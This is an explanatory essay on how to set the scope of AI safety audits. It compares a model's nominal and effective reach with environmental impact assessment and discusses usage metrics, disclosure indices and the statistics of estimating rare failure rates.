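# Setting the scope of AI safety audits by a system's reach across users and integrations

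## What does the scope of an AI safety audit cover?

An AI safety audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by a qualified party who then gives others some assurance that the company's claims are true or that the system meets a standard. The audit's scope is what the auditor examines and what the auditor leaves out. For a lift or a bridge, the scope mostly follows from the object itself. The scope is harder to define for an AI model because the same model can run inside many products from many firms, and its answers feed into decisions about people who have never used any of those products. Someone therefore has to choose the scope, and that choice can determine the audit's finding before any testing starts.

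### Audits and their neighbours

People who work on AI oversight often use "audit", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" interchangeably, as Bogen noted in *Assessing AI* (2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights non-profit. In a talk that year, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen gave a hypothetical example of the practical problems this causes. Everyone in a room agrees that auditing matters, then discovers that one person meant the most advanced general models and another meant simple classifiers.

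*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines most of these activities separately. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment whose result a qualified party vouches for. A benchmark score is therefore an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when an auditor uses it to support a conclusion about a claim or a standard.

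Impact assessment starts with the people a system could affect and what it could do to them. The fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act, for example, compares the harms that a high-risk system is likely to cause with the rights in the EU Charter. Companies often write such assessments about their own products. Bogen thinks these self-assessments are useful for finding risks but unlikely on their own to give outsiders lasting confidence. An auditor can check the company's impact assessment as part of the audit.

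### Model, system, application, and the people around them

In a hypothetical chatbot that a chain of clinics offers its patients, the model is the trained network that turns one text into another. The system is the model plus what makes it usable: standing instructions, input and output filters, a search tool, memory, and servers. The application is that system used for a particular job, here answering patients' questions about medicines and appointments.

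Deciding where the AI application ends takes judgement. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes an assessment catalogue that draws the line by function. In a self-driving car, the AI application includes the software that checks the pedestrian detector's outputs for consistency, but not the software that plans the route. The same rule would include the filter on the chatbot's answers but exclude the clinic's appointment calendar. That seems right if the chatbot only answers questions. If it can also cancel appointments, its mistakes would affect patients through the calendar, which a boundary drawn by function would leave out.

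Even "the model" is a loose term, so two auditors who both write "we audited the model" may have examined quite different things. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI as an integrated system, divides a system into data and input, model, output, and user interaction stages. It reports that 67.2% of the articles explicitly discussed the model stage, but in the review that stage includes plug-ins, small software services and licensing agreements as well as weights and decision thresholds.

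The company that trained the model behind the clinic's chatbot is the developer. The software firm that builds the chatbot around that model is an integrator, and the clinic chain that offers it to patients is the deployer. A patient who types a question is a user. Her father, whose pills she sorts on the chatbot's advice, is an affected non-user because the advice affects him even though he doesn't use the chatbot. The connection that lets the model work inside the clinic's product is an integration, and any system that depends on the model's outputs, directly or through other systems, is a downstream system.

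One firm can hold several of these roles. Brundage and colleagues define developers as companies that train models from scratch or significantly extend a model's capabilities, by further training or by adding features such as tool use. An integrator can therefore become a developer by adding enough. Their proposal excludes companies that only deploy or integrate models, arguing that an improvement to the underlying model benefits everything built on it. They concede that particular high-risk deployments also need their own assessments.

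*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examines the same supply chain from the perspective of practising auditors and finds it difficult to audit. If a vendor runs the controls that matter and the company selling the service does not, they argue, the audit's scope should include the vendor's controls. But vendors subcontract to other vendors, contracts may not give an auditor access to those subcontractors, and nobody has settled who pays.

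### The choices inside a scope

The word "scope" has several meanings in writing on AI audits. Ema and colleagues use it for the parts under examination, while Bogen uses "scope of inquiry" for how open or narrow the question is. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses it for the baseline against which a system is judged, and so sorts audits into ethical, legal and technical ones. Each meaning involves a different choice, and a usable scope has to record all three separately. It helps to divide scope into object, risks, people affected, period and depth.

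The object of the audit comes first because the rest of the scope depends on it. Ema and colleagues separate audits of a running service from audits of the provider's internal controls, such as its rules, approvals and staff training. They expect the results to disappoint unless everyone agrees beforehand which parts the auditor will examine, because the two kinds of audit use such different methods. The object can also include hardware. An audit of a face-recognition login may have to cover the camera, since a poor one degrades the whole system.

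Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out slower changes in society, such as the loss of skills as people hand over analytical work to AI. That limit is defensible for an audit of one company, but it means the clinic's chatbot could pass even if the nurses were gradually losing the ability to work without it.

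The people affected by an AI system are easy to confuse with its users. Ema and colleagues discuss a hiring tool that human resources departments use to judge job seekers' applications and interview recordings. They suggest that the audit's scope include whether the employer tells applicants that an AI is scoring them. An auditor who asked only the recruiters would learn their opinion of the tool but could miss how it affects applicants.

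The period an audit covers matters more for AI than for most audited things, because developers keep changing the system. Ema and colleagues treat a year as the normal audit interval, but warn that a system that continues to learn can give a different answer to the same input after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when they no longer apply. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes audits as generally happening before deployment, whereas Bogen expects the most useful findings to come from examining systems in their actual setting. A scope should at least give the system's version and the dates covered.

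Depth is how much of the system's inner workings the auditor can examine. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send queries and read the answers, while one with "white-box" access can also inspect the model's weights and training data. Depth matters because, as Bogen points out, a system can pass statistical tests for bias on its outputs while relying on unacceptable stereotypes that those tests do not reveal. Depth also limits how much confidence a finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues express this confidence as a scale of assurance levels.

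### How two honest audits can disagree

Suppose two auditors examine the model behind the clinic's chatbot. The first gets the bare model from its developer and asks it 500 questions about doses. Every answer is either correct or a referral to a pharmacist, so she concludes that the model handles medicines safely. The second examines the clinic's product, where the same model reads patient records and can approve repeat prescriptions. The software around the model trims long records to save space, and in one test it removes the line about a newly prescribed drug. The model then approves a repeat prescription that is dangerous in combination with that drug, and the second auditor concludes that the model is not safe to handle medicines.

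Both auditors tested correctly, and the model behaved in the same kind of way in both audits. The hospital makes a mistake if it treats the first finding as a judgment of the product, or the second as a judgment of every product that uses the model. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole from one part or a simplified version of it. The error can be falsely reassuring, as with the first audit here, or falsely alarming, since good controls can keep the risk low even when a model's raw capabilities are worrying. Neither report would have done harm if its conclusion, and not just an appendix, had stated what was audited.

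An auditor and a company can agree on which system to audit and still disagree about the findings. Bogen recounts how an independent monitor and the lending company Upstart, looking at the same lending system, reached an impasse over whether a workable model existed that was as accurate as the baseline and had less disparate impact. They disagreed about how the measurements should treat statistical uncertainty, so the parties also need to agree on the method in advance.

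### Breadth and independence

Bogen's report classifies assessments by the assessor's independence and by their breadth, which ranges from an open search for any harm to a single measurement. The clinic's chatbot can illustrate the report's four levels of breadth.

| Level | What the assessor looks for | Example in Bogen's report | The clinic's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Harms of any kind, known or not | Testers probing OpenAI's GPT-4o for novel risks | Patients and nurses use it freely and note what goes wrong |
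| Structured | Harms on a set list | A public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, with 21 categories | The assessor works through a list of patients' rights |
| Focused | One harm, by several methods | A system's effect on elections | Overdoses: test answers, interviews, a look at emergency procedures |
| Specific | One harm, against a metric or requirement | A hiring tool's selection rates by group | Wrong doses in a fixed set of questions, against a preset limit |

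New York City's Local Law 144 shows the advantage of a narrow scope. It requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, based on an "impact ratio", which is the selection rate for one demographic group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70, below the 80% mark that US employment tests commonly use. Anyone can compare these ratios across employers. But as Bogen pointed out in the talk, such an audit is poorly suited to finding a form of discrimination that nobody thought to measure. Broad searches can find it, but critics can more easily dismiss them as unrigorous, and a company running its own broad search has great freedom to avoid examining its weak spots.

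An audit's independence ranges from low, where a company examines itself, to high, where the company controls neither the questions nor the publication of the answers. Bogen rates two quite different audits of hiring software companies as moderately independent. HireVue commissioned an outside audit and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. Pymetrics paid academic researchers through a university grant before they delivered results, and its contract barred it from editing findings except to protect proprietary information. The second arrangement plainly deserves more trust, though other scholars still criticised it for apparent conflicts of interest. More independence often means less access. A journalist, for example, can ask any question but can usually examine only the public version of a system.

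The two axes are a good way to sort proposals, but neither records how far beyond the model the assessor follows its effects. An open-ended inquiry can be limited to one clinic, while an audit that measures a single ratio can cover hiring across a city. Bogen also deliberately sets aside whether an assessment examines a technical artefact, people and technology together, or an organisation.

### Nominal and effective reach

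That missing distance is the system's reach, which can be defined in two ways. Nominal reach is everyone a company officially offers the system to and everything it officially connects the system to. Account totals and partner lists describe it. Effective reach is the people, systems and decisions that the system's behaviour can materially change through the access it has in practice. "Effective reach" is a working definition, not an established term in auditing, so it should be tested on some awkward cases.

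A registered user who never logs in falls within a system's nominal reach. If nobody else uses the system in ways that affect her, she is outside its effective reach, and counting her among the people at risk from bad answers inflates the total. The company may still hold her personal details, which could be stolen. Because effective reach covers only people the system's behaviour can affect, an audit that includes information security needs a separate count of the people whose data the company stores.

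A patient whose doctor uses a model has no account and appears in no user statistics, yet the model's suggestion may alter his treatment, which puts him within effective reach. The word "materially" in the definition is hard to apply here. If the doctor would have prescribed the same drug anyway, the model changed nothing for the patient, and an auditor cannot learn that from the model's output alone. Somebody has to watch how staff use the model. Bogen cites a study of a hospital AI tool in which researchers found that nurses played an important part in interpreting its recommendations and passing them on. Each patient's exposure, meaning an occasion on which the output can affect him, depended on nurses, whose role a test of the software would have missed.

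If twelve engineers use a model to control chemical dosing at a city's waterworks, its nominal reach is twelve people and one plant. Its effective reach includes everyone who drinks the water, if the model can actually change the dose. If it only recommends a setting, and an engineer checks each one against an independent reading, its errors have much smaller consequences. But if the engineers routinely approve whatever it recommends, the official description of the model as an adviser no longer matches its access in practice. The auditor has to examine the permissions, the physical limits on the pumps and the engineers' habits before estimating the model's reach, and the number of users will be almost no help.

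## Why can a dam's impacts be drawn on a map when a model's cannot?

The waterworks model is an easy case in one respect, because an auditor can follow the pipes to find out whom it could harm. Environmental assessors often work this way. An environmental impact assessment is a study, usually done before construction, of what a project such as a dam would do to the land, water, wildlife and people around it. Assessors have argued for more than fifty years about where "around it" ends, and some AI researchers have turned to their methods. Those methods only partly suit a model that runs in thousands of clinics. The usual explanation, that environmental harm is local and AI harm is global, is too simple.

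### Screening, scoping and the area of influence

Assessors first decide whether a project needs a full study, which they call screening. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for major actions that significantly affect the environment. *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment in several fields by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes a 2014 case in which Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. The use of federal land triggered an assessment. The company's consultants sent people to record the state of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species and the historic remains. They then compared the plan with a smaller one and with no construction. Because the plan named particular acres, the consultants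 knew where to look. *Assembling Accountability* also warns that companies can be expected to reshape their projects to avoid assessment if the law leaves too many exemptions.

Scoping comes next. It determines which issues, places and alternatives the assessors will examine, and outsiders can take part. According to the Bureau of Land Management's *Consultation and Coordination*, the agency spent more than eleven weeks asking the public what its study should cover when the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline's right to cross federal land came up for renewal in 2001.

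The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's investor in private companies, sets the geographic part of the scope in its Performance Standard 1 (IFC, 2012). It tells clients to assess risks within a project's "area of influence", which covers much more than the construction site. For a dam, the area would include the wall, the reservoir and the access roads. It would also include unplanned but predictable developments, even if they happen later or somewhere else, such as a town that grows up along the new road. If the dam holds back silt that feeds a fishery downstream, the villages that live off the fishery are inside the area too.

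Suppose the national grid company pays for the power line that connects the dam to its customers. IFC still counts the line as an "associated facility" if nobody would have built or expanded it without the dam and the dam would not be viable without it. This rule stops a developer from narrowing the assessment by having someone else pay for a damaging part of the project.

An assessment of cumulative effects starts instead with a resource that people value, such as a species of fish, and adds up what everyone does to it. Suppose the fish need 70% of a river's normal summer flow, and eight farms and factories each draw off 4%. Any one of them alone would leave 96% and easily pass its own assessment, but together they leave 68%, and the fish die. To keep the sum manageable, IFC includes only areas or resources that the project itself uses or directly affects, and only other developments that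 already exist or are planned or reasonably defined. The effects must also be ones that scientists or the affected communities consider important.

### What the Alaskan map captured and what it missed

The Trans-Alaska Pipeline was an early and very large test of such boundaries. It runs about 789 miles from the Prudhoe Bay oil fields in the north to the port of Valdez on the south coast. *Environmental Impact Analysis*, a US Geological Survey circular by Brew, explains how a government task force assessed the proposal in the early 1970s with no precedent to follow.

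The company had applied to build a pipeline, but the analysts drew their boundary to include the oil field, the tankers that would carry the oil from Valdez to ports on the US west coast, and a gas pipeline that would probably follow. Nobody had yet proposed a route for the gas pipeline, so they assessed four hypothetical ones. The oil pipeline and oil field would occupy only 940 of Alaska's 572,000 square miles, but Brew reported that their effects would extend far beyond that area.

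An overland route through Canada would have avoided both the sea and the main earthquake zones, and Brew concluded that such a route would do the least environmental damage. Much of the case for Canada would have disappeared if the analysts had left out the tankers and ended their assessment at the port of Valdez. The government still chose the Alaskan route, giving more weight to developing the oil quickly.

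Even a good map did not show the analysts how harm would travel. A plant at Valdez was to treat the tankers' ballast water and release it into the port, along with an estimated 2.4 to 26 barrels of oil a day. The analysts knew where salmon and herring lived at different stages of life, but to predict the damage they also needed to know where currents would carry the oily water, how it would change on the way, and what each concentration would do to the fish. Brew called this "linkage" information and described its limits as the greatest problem in the analysis. Where nobody had studied a pathway well enough, the analysts said they could not make a rigorous prediction. An AI auditor who cannot see how a clinic uses a model's answers should likewise say that they cannot rigorously predict the harm.

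A federal district court found that the statement met all the Act's requirements, according to ELR's *Wilderness Soc'y v. Morton* (1972), an entry in an environmental law reporter. But Data & Society's *Measuring Justice*, drawing on the work of the environmental scholar Rabel Burdge, reports that Inuit leaders feared what the construction and the influx of workers would do to their way of life, and that the statement did not fully examine those effects. Brew lists Native communities among the topics studied and faster cultural change among the unavoidable effects, so the complaint must be about how deeply the analysts examined the subject.

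The problem with the tankers was different, because the analysts had named tanker accidents as one of the main threats and the danger was inside their boundary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Grounding of Tanker Caps Lengthy Debate Over Risks*, the statement repeatedly referred to a "modern" tanker system, and in 1972 the interior secretary told Congress that new American ships on the route would need double bottoms. By August 1977, with the pipeline nearly complete, it was clear that only a handful of the ships would have them. Earlier that year, government scientists had reported that a glacier near the route was becoming unstable and that icebergs were drifting into the approach to Valdez more often than anyone had suspected.

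In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound. An Exxon spokesman said it had been trying to avoid ice. The newspaper's account, published within days of the accident, came too early to establish how much oil a double bottom would have held in. The analysts had the right stretch of water on their map, but the fleet that sailed through it was different from the one described to Congress.

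### Four assumptions behind the map

An area of influence is practical to draw when the project stays in one place, its effects weaken with distance, the assessor can identify the community it affects, and its design is settled before the assessment begins. A dam meets these conditions fairly well, but a deployed model meets none of them well.

A dam stands in one valley, but a developer can copy a model to a second data centre without altering the original. If the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can run copies that the developer never sees. The clinic's chatbot may run on a server in one country, serve patients in another, and depend on filters written by a firm in a third. An auditor cannot tell from these locations who receives the chatbot's advice, and may not be able to tell who is responsible for it. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic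 Systems with Impact Assessments*, point out that one company may use a component made by another and sell the result to a third, with no clear line between their responsibilities.

Distance is a rough guide to the effects of physical projects. Oil thins out as it spreads through water, though rivers carry silt and fish migrate. A chatbot gives the same advice, with the same mistakes, a thousand miles from the server. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 questions, and patients at each clinic ask 50 questions a day. One clinic would see the error about once in 200 days, and the staff might put it down to bad luck. Across 2,000 clinics it would happen about ten times a day. Watkins and colleagues similarly describe algorithmic harms as often dispersed and hard to anticipate, and sometimes falling on a widely spread population far from the source. Checks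 reduce the effect of a model's mistakes wherever patients live. A pharmacist who reads every prescription protects patients equally well next door to the data centre and on another continent.

IFC defines "Affected Communities" as local communities that a project directly affects. People in a valley below a proposed dam can usually find out about it and hold a meeting. The chatbot's patients mostly don't know each other, and the father whose daughter sorts his pills may not know that a model was involved. Watkins and colleagues recall the philosopher John Dewey's observation that a scattered public has difficulty recognising itself as a public. Some groups are easy to identify, though, such as the people who drink the city's water or those who applied for a particular job.

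People may find new uses for a system after it is deployed. Watkins and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which were originally meant to help financial institutions resell debt to one another. Landlords and insurers now use them to judge applicants and set premiums, so their consequences spread without anyone having to alter the scores. Developers also keep correcting, updating and expanding the system itself. The Alaskan fleet departed from the original promises over about five years, whereas a software firm can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions overnight.

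Updates should worry an auditor most because they can make a finished audit out of date, while a missing location makes an audit harder to plan. Watkins and colleagues note that some effects come to light before release and others afterwards, so one assessment at either stage is not enough for a model that changes every few weeks.

### Environmental effects without a map, and AI with one

Environmental assessors also deal with effects that have no useful boundary on a map. IFC requires clients to consider greenhouse gas emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to global warming wherever a project releases it. Assessors cannot trace that tonne to a particular flood. They estimate the quantity released and rely on climate science to estimate the consequences, though courts have had to rule on which downstream emissions to count.

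An AI auditor could similarly multiply the rate of dangerous answers by the number of uses. The total would show how often the model fails, but not how much harm it causes. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas a wrong dose may be harmless to one patient and fatal to another. The auditor would still need to know who was asking and whether anyone checked the answer.

Some parts of an AI system can be drawn on a map. A data centre occupies land and uses local electricity and water, and an environmental assessor can study it like any other large building. Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, want auditors to trace the materials as well, from the mines that supply the metals to the dumps that receive the discarded electronics. They argue that researchers have paid growing attention to AI's carbon emissions and much less to its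 effects on water, land and wildlife.

The laws that apply to an AI system also depend on location. New York City's rule on hiring tools applies only there, so the public may be able to look up a tool's selection rates in the city but find nothing about the same tool elsewhere. A company may also limit a product's nominal reach by offering it only in some countries. If a firm in one of those countries builds the model into software that it sells abroad, the model's effective reach may still include the countries that the company excluded.

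Language is harder to place on a map. If engineers have tested a safety filter mainly in English, it may miss dangerous content in Somali. Two patients in the same waiting room could then receive advice of different quality from the same chatbot. An auditor who divided the service by country would miss that difference, because Somali speakers would have weaker protection wherever they live.

So an AI system may need several maps, depending on the risk. Auditors could use a map of a data centre's water supply to find people downstream of the cooling plant, but they would need something else, which might include a list of languages, to find patients who receive bad advice.

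### What AI researchers have borrowed

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) compares environmental impact statements with the documents that AI developers write about their systems. According to the paper, agencies assessed projects piece by piece, lost sight of the combined effects, and often used the statements to justify what they already meant to do. But the law also made agencies respond to every public comment, which opened up decisions that officials had previously made among themselves. The number of comments can become a burden, as in 2020, when one project drew about 59,000.

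Mehta and colleagues' main AI example is the model card, a short document that describes a model's performance at one moment. An early card covered a model that detects smiles in photographs, and recorded its errors with attention to differences by age, gender and race. Such a card is helpful for a single classifier, but they argue that it would explain little about BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models and safety filters and drew on user feedback. A separate card for each part would not show how a change in one part alters the behaviour of another. They find the opposite fault in the impact assessments that Canada and China use, which discuss effects but reveal too little about design.

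Mehta and colleagues propose documentation that changes with the system. It would be based on the "Reward Report", in which developers record what they want a system to optimise, how they expect it to behave and what they later change. They admit that these reports do not track performance over time, and suggest adding standard measurements and a way to sort users' complaints. They give examples but have not tested the proposal, so it is unclear whether developers would keep such records honestly or whether auditors could handle the volume. The Alaskan tankers do support their complaint about snapshots, though, because a log of changes to the fleet would have shown regulators, twelve years before the accident, that the ships no longer matched the assessment.

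Rakova and Dobbe draw a different lesson from environmental work. They argue that harm arises from the relationship between an algorithm, the people who live with it and their physical surroundings, so testing the algorithm alone cannot reveal it. They recommend "place-based" audits, which examine a system where people encounter it. In forest management, for example, monitoring algorithms rely mostly on satellite images and sensors, which work at a different scale from the knowledge of people who use the forest. In Nepal, researchers also found that local knowledge varied with gender, literacy and caste.

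Rakova and Dobbe would therefore have auditors ask whether a system, or the internet connection it needs, leads to unfair outcomes, whether its material effects differ between communities, and whether those communities can see the data. They also want residents to develop their own audit tools and have a real way to seek redress. As a model for giving communities power over technology, they cite a Māori data licence that requires any benefits from the data to flow back to its source.

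This argument is persuasive for auditing a data centre, or a welfare system that serves one city. It is also somewhat persuasive for the clinic's chatbot, since two clinics with the same software may have quite different habits of checking its answers. But Rakova and Dobbe offer questions rather than a completed audit, and they acknowledge that others still have to connect the ideas to policy and practice in particular fields. The number of places is also a problem, since a model that runs in 2,000 clinics has at least 2,000 of them to consider.

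An auditor could visit a dozen of the clinics, chosen to differ in language, staffing and the chatbot's power to approve prescriptions. The visits could reveal unforeseen ways that harm happens, but not how common each one is, because the clinics would not be a random sample.

### Which environmental rules fit a model

IFC's standard applies the area of influence only to projects with "specifically identified physical elements" that are likely to cause harm. Under a separate rule, a business that has not yet decided what to build, such as a fund that intends to invest in new facilities, sets up a process for identifying risks later, once it reasonably understands the physical assets. The developer of a general-purpose model is more like that fund than like a dam builder. It cannot assess the clinic's chatbot before anyone has thought of building it, but it can commit to a further assessment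 when an integrator proposes to use the model for medicine.

The test for associated facilities fits AI systems badly. A power station built solely for a data centre might pass it. The clinic's appointment calendar would fail because it existed before the chatbot. A plug-in written especially for the chatbot would probably also fail, since the chatbot could work without it. Almost no single integration is essential to a widely used model, so applying the test literally would exclude most of the connections through which the model can do harm. What a connection lets the model change matters more to an AI audit than whether the model needs it.

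IFC's treatment of unplanned but predictable developments fits AI models much better. A company may sell a chatbot for office work, but it can easily predict that people will ask about their medicines. An audit that left out medical questions because the sales material doesn't mention them would make the same mistake as a dam assessment that left out the town beside the new road.

IFC also separates what a client must examine from what it must fix. When third parties cause harm inside the area of influence, the client must respond in proportion to its control and influence over them. The developer of the clinic's model could have a duty to find out whether nurses check the model's answers, even though the developer has no power over the nurses. It might respond by changing the product or its contract with the integrator. Without this distinction, a company has a reason to keep the scope small,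 because it would seem liable for everything inside.

Cumulative assessment may be the most useful idea to borrow, since it starts with whoever suffers the effects and needs no fixed site. Suppose a woman applies for jobs at five companies that use the same screening model. The model misreads a gap in her employment history, and all five reject her. Each company's audit might find an acceptable error rate, just as each farm on the river, taken alone, left enough water for the fish. A water authority can add up what the farms take, but an auditor working for one employer would see only one rejection and would normally have no right to ask the other four companies about theirs.

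## How is a model's reach across users measured?

Adding up a model's effects across five employers or 2,000 clinics requires some count of how much people use it. Companies publish several such counts, and the best known is the number of weekly users. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). Weekly users are a fair measure of nominal reach, and some laws use similar headcounts to decide which companies have extra duties, but an auditor needs much more information to estimate effective reach.

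### What each count leaves out

ChatGPT's consumer plans passed 100 million weekly users in early 2024, 400 million in early 2025 and 700 million later that year, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, an article about OpenAI's research on its users. The article adds that OpenAI may have counted people twice if they used the chatbot on two devices without logging in. Shared accounts cause the opposite error, since a family with one login counts as one user.

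A headcount also doesn't show how heavily people use a system. ChatGPT's users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure that appears in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. There were 700 million users at about that time, so the average was roughly 25 messages per user per week. That average could come from everyone sending about 25 messages, or from most people asking a single question and a few talking to the chatbot for hours every night. An auditor concerned about emotional dependence needs to know how use is distributed.

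Every count also leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it. If 100 doctors consult a model and each treats 1,500 patients, the company counts 100 users, but the model may influence the care of 150,000 people.

| Count | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Comparing consumer products | Duplicate and shared accounts, intensity of use, affected non-users |
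| Business accounts | Finding organisations to question | Size: one account may be a three-person office or a chain of 2,000 clinics |
| Messages | Estimating how often a model could fail | Stakes: "thanks" counts the same as a question about an overdose |
| Tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes | Measuring total load, including automated use | Importance: summarising a novel takes far more tokens than rejecting a job applicant |
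| Downloads of open weights | Showing interest in a model that other people run | Repeat downloads by automated software, copies passed on elsewhere, copies nobody runs |

For most audits the best unit is the exposure, but companies rarely publish that count. The clinic chain could count the repeat prescriptions its chatbot approves, and an employer could count the applicants its screening tool scores. Deployers hold these counts, and the developer may never see them. The auditor can at least use business accounts to identify whom to ask, and as starting points for mapping which products depend on the model.

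### What usage studies can see

Developers that host their own chatbots hold records of what people ask, but reading them would invade users' privacy. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic described a system that uses an AI model to study conversations in bulk, so that human reviewers don't have to read them. The paper reports the most common uses of Anthropic's Claude chatbot on the free and Pro plans, and differences between users who speak different languages.

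Clio first has a model extract a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out personal details. It groups similar descriptions into clusters and writes a summary of each one. It discards clusters with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users. Another model then grades the privacy of each remaining summary from 1, for names or other direct identifiers, to 5, for only general details. The description of the grading and the 50-conversation example come from *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output.

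That cut-off is sensible for privacy, but it can hide rare dangerous uses. Suppose a company analyses a sample of a million conversations, and one in 25,000 involves a particular dangerous use. With a threshold of 50, the summary would either omit those 40 or so conversations or merge them into a broader, more innocent-looking cluster. Across 100 million conversations, the same use would occur about 4,000 times. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to search for specific harms as well as list common uses. Lowering the threshold would also help, but it would make the summaries easier to trace to individuals.

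In the main study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated software to sort a representative sample of consumer conversations into categories. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, while the HBS AI Institute describes a sample of about 1.1 million and adds that no member of the research team saw the content of users' messages. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male, but that gap had narrowed greatly, and growth was faster in lower-income countries. More than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to paid work.

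These results help an auditor decide what to test. If most use is personal, a test set of office tasks represents a minority of exposures. But the sample leaves out some users who matter for safety. United Nations University points out that it excludes business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who was not logged in, and that the software makes more mistakes with nuanced or multilingual conversations. The study would therefore miss a teenager who confides in ChatGPT, as well as the clinic's chatbot, because patients reach the model through a business product.

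### What developers disclose

Most developers publish much less about use than Anthropic and OpenAI do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The companies averaged about 41% overall, 25% on usage data and 29% on impact. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

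The questions on impact are close to what an auditor would want to know. They cover the five leading products that use the model inside and outside the company, the monthly users of the internal ones, the split between consumers and businesses, and the five largest government contracts. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, scored far above the rest on usage and impact. But a high score does not always mean that a company knows the answers, because Wan and colleagues also award a point when a developer admits that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. They report that IBM and Writer both lack information from their customers about how heavily people use their models and for what, so an auditor would still have to go to the customers.

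*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* now barely covers the people a model affects. The first edition (2023) asked developers about affected individuals and affected sectors of the economy, and no developer scored a point on either. The 2025 edition replaced those questions with ones about the make-up of applications and users, which companies are more likely to be able to answer. However, someone could read a perfect set of answers and still not know how many patients or job applicants the model affects.

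Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 providers for Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They conclude that the public has more information about AI use than ever before, thanks mostly to a few leading companies, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

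### From clean tests to real uses

An auditor who knows roughly how often people use a system can use its failure rate in testing to estimate how many failures to expect. If the system fails with probability p on each use, and people use it N times, the expected number of failures is N × p. A chatbot that fails once in a million messages and handles 2.5 billion messages a day would fail about 2,500 times a day.

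The auditor has to estimate the failure rate, p, from tests. Suppose she runs n independent tests and sees no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and it drops to 5% when n × p is about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such sets of n tests would include a failure, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

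| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail as many as 30,000 times in 100 million uses. Lowering that limit to one failure takes about 300 million clean tests, three times the number of uses. Even then, with one failure expected, the chance of at least one is about 63%. The first auditor asked the clinic's model 500 questions about doses and found no failures, which rules out only failure rates above 0.6%. If patients ask 100,000 questions a day, the model could still give as many as 600 bad answers a day.

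These are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. They also hold only if the auditor tested well. If she wrote 100 questions and paraphrased each one 100 times, the 10,000 results are not independent, and in the worst case they provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which support a ceiling of only 3%. If the person or program that marks the answers misses half of the bad ones, the ceiling doubles. If she tested in English while a third of the patients write in Somali, her results set no ceiling for the Somali speakers.

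Auditors can find failures faster by deliberately choosing hard questions, but they can't multiply the resulting failure rate by total usage to estimate how many failures occur in practice. A 9% failure rate on the hardest conversations a company could assemble does not imply a 9% failure rate among its users. A sound audit needs both a random sample of ordinary use, to estimate how often failures occur, and a set of hard questions, to find what can go wrong.

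### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to show

Even when a model passes every safety test, the results can contain more information than a pass or fail. A model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so a prompt that it refuses today might get dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest probabilities to predict what will happen when people send many more prompts.

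The prediction relies on a pattern among those riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by about the same fraction. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this.

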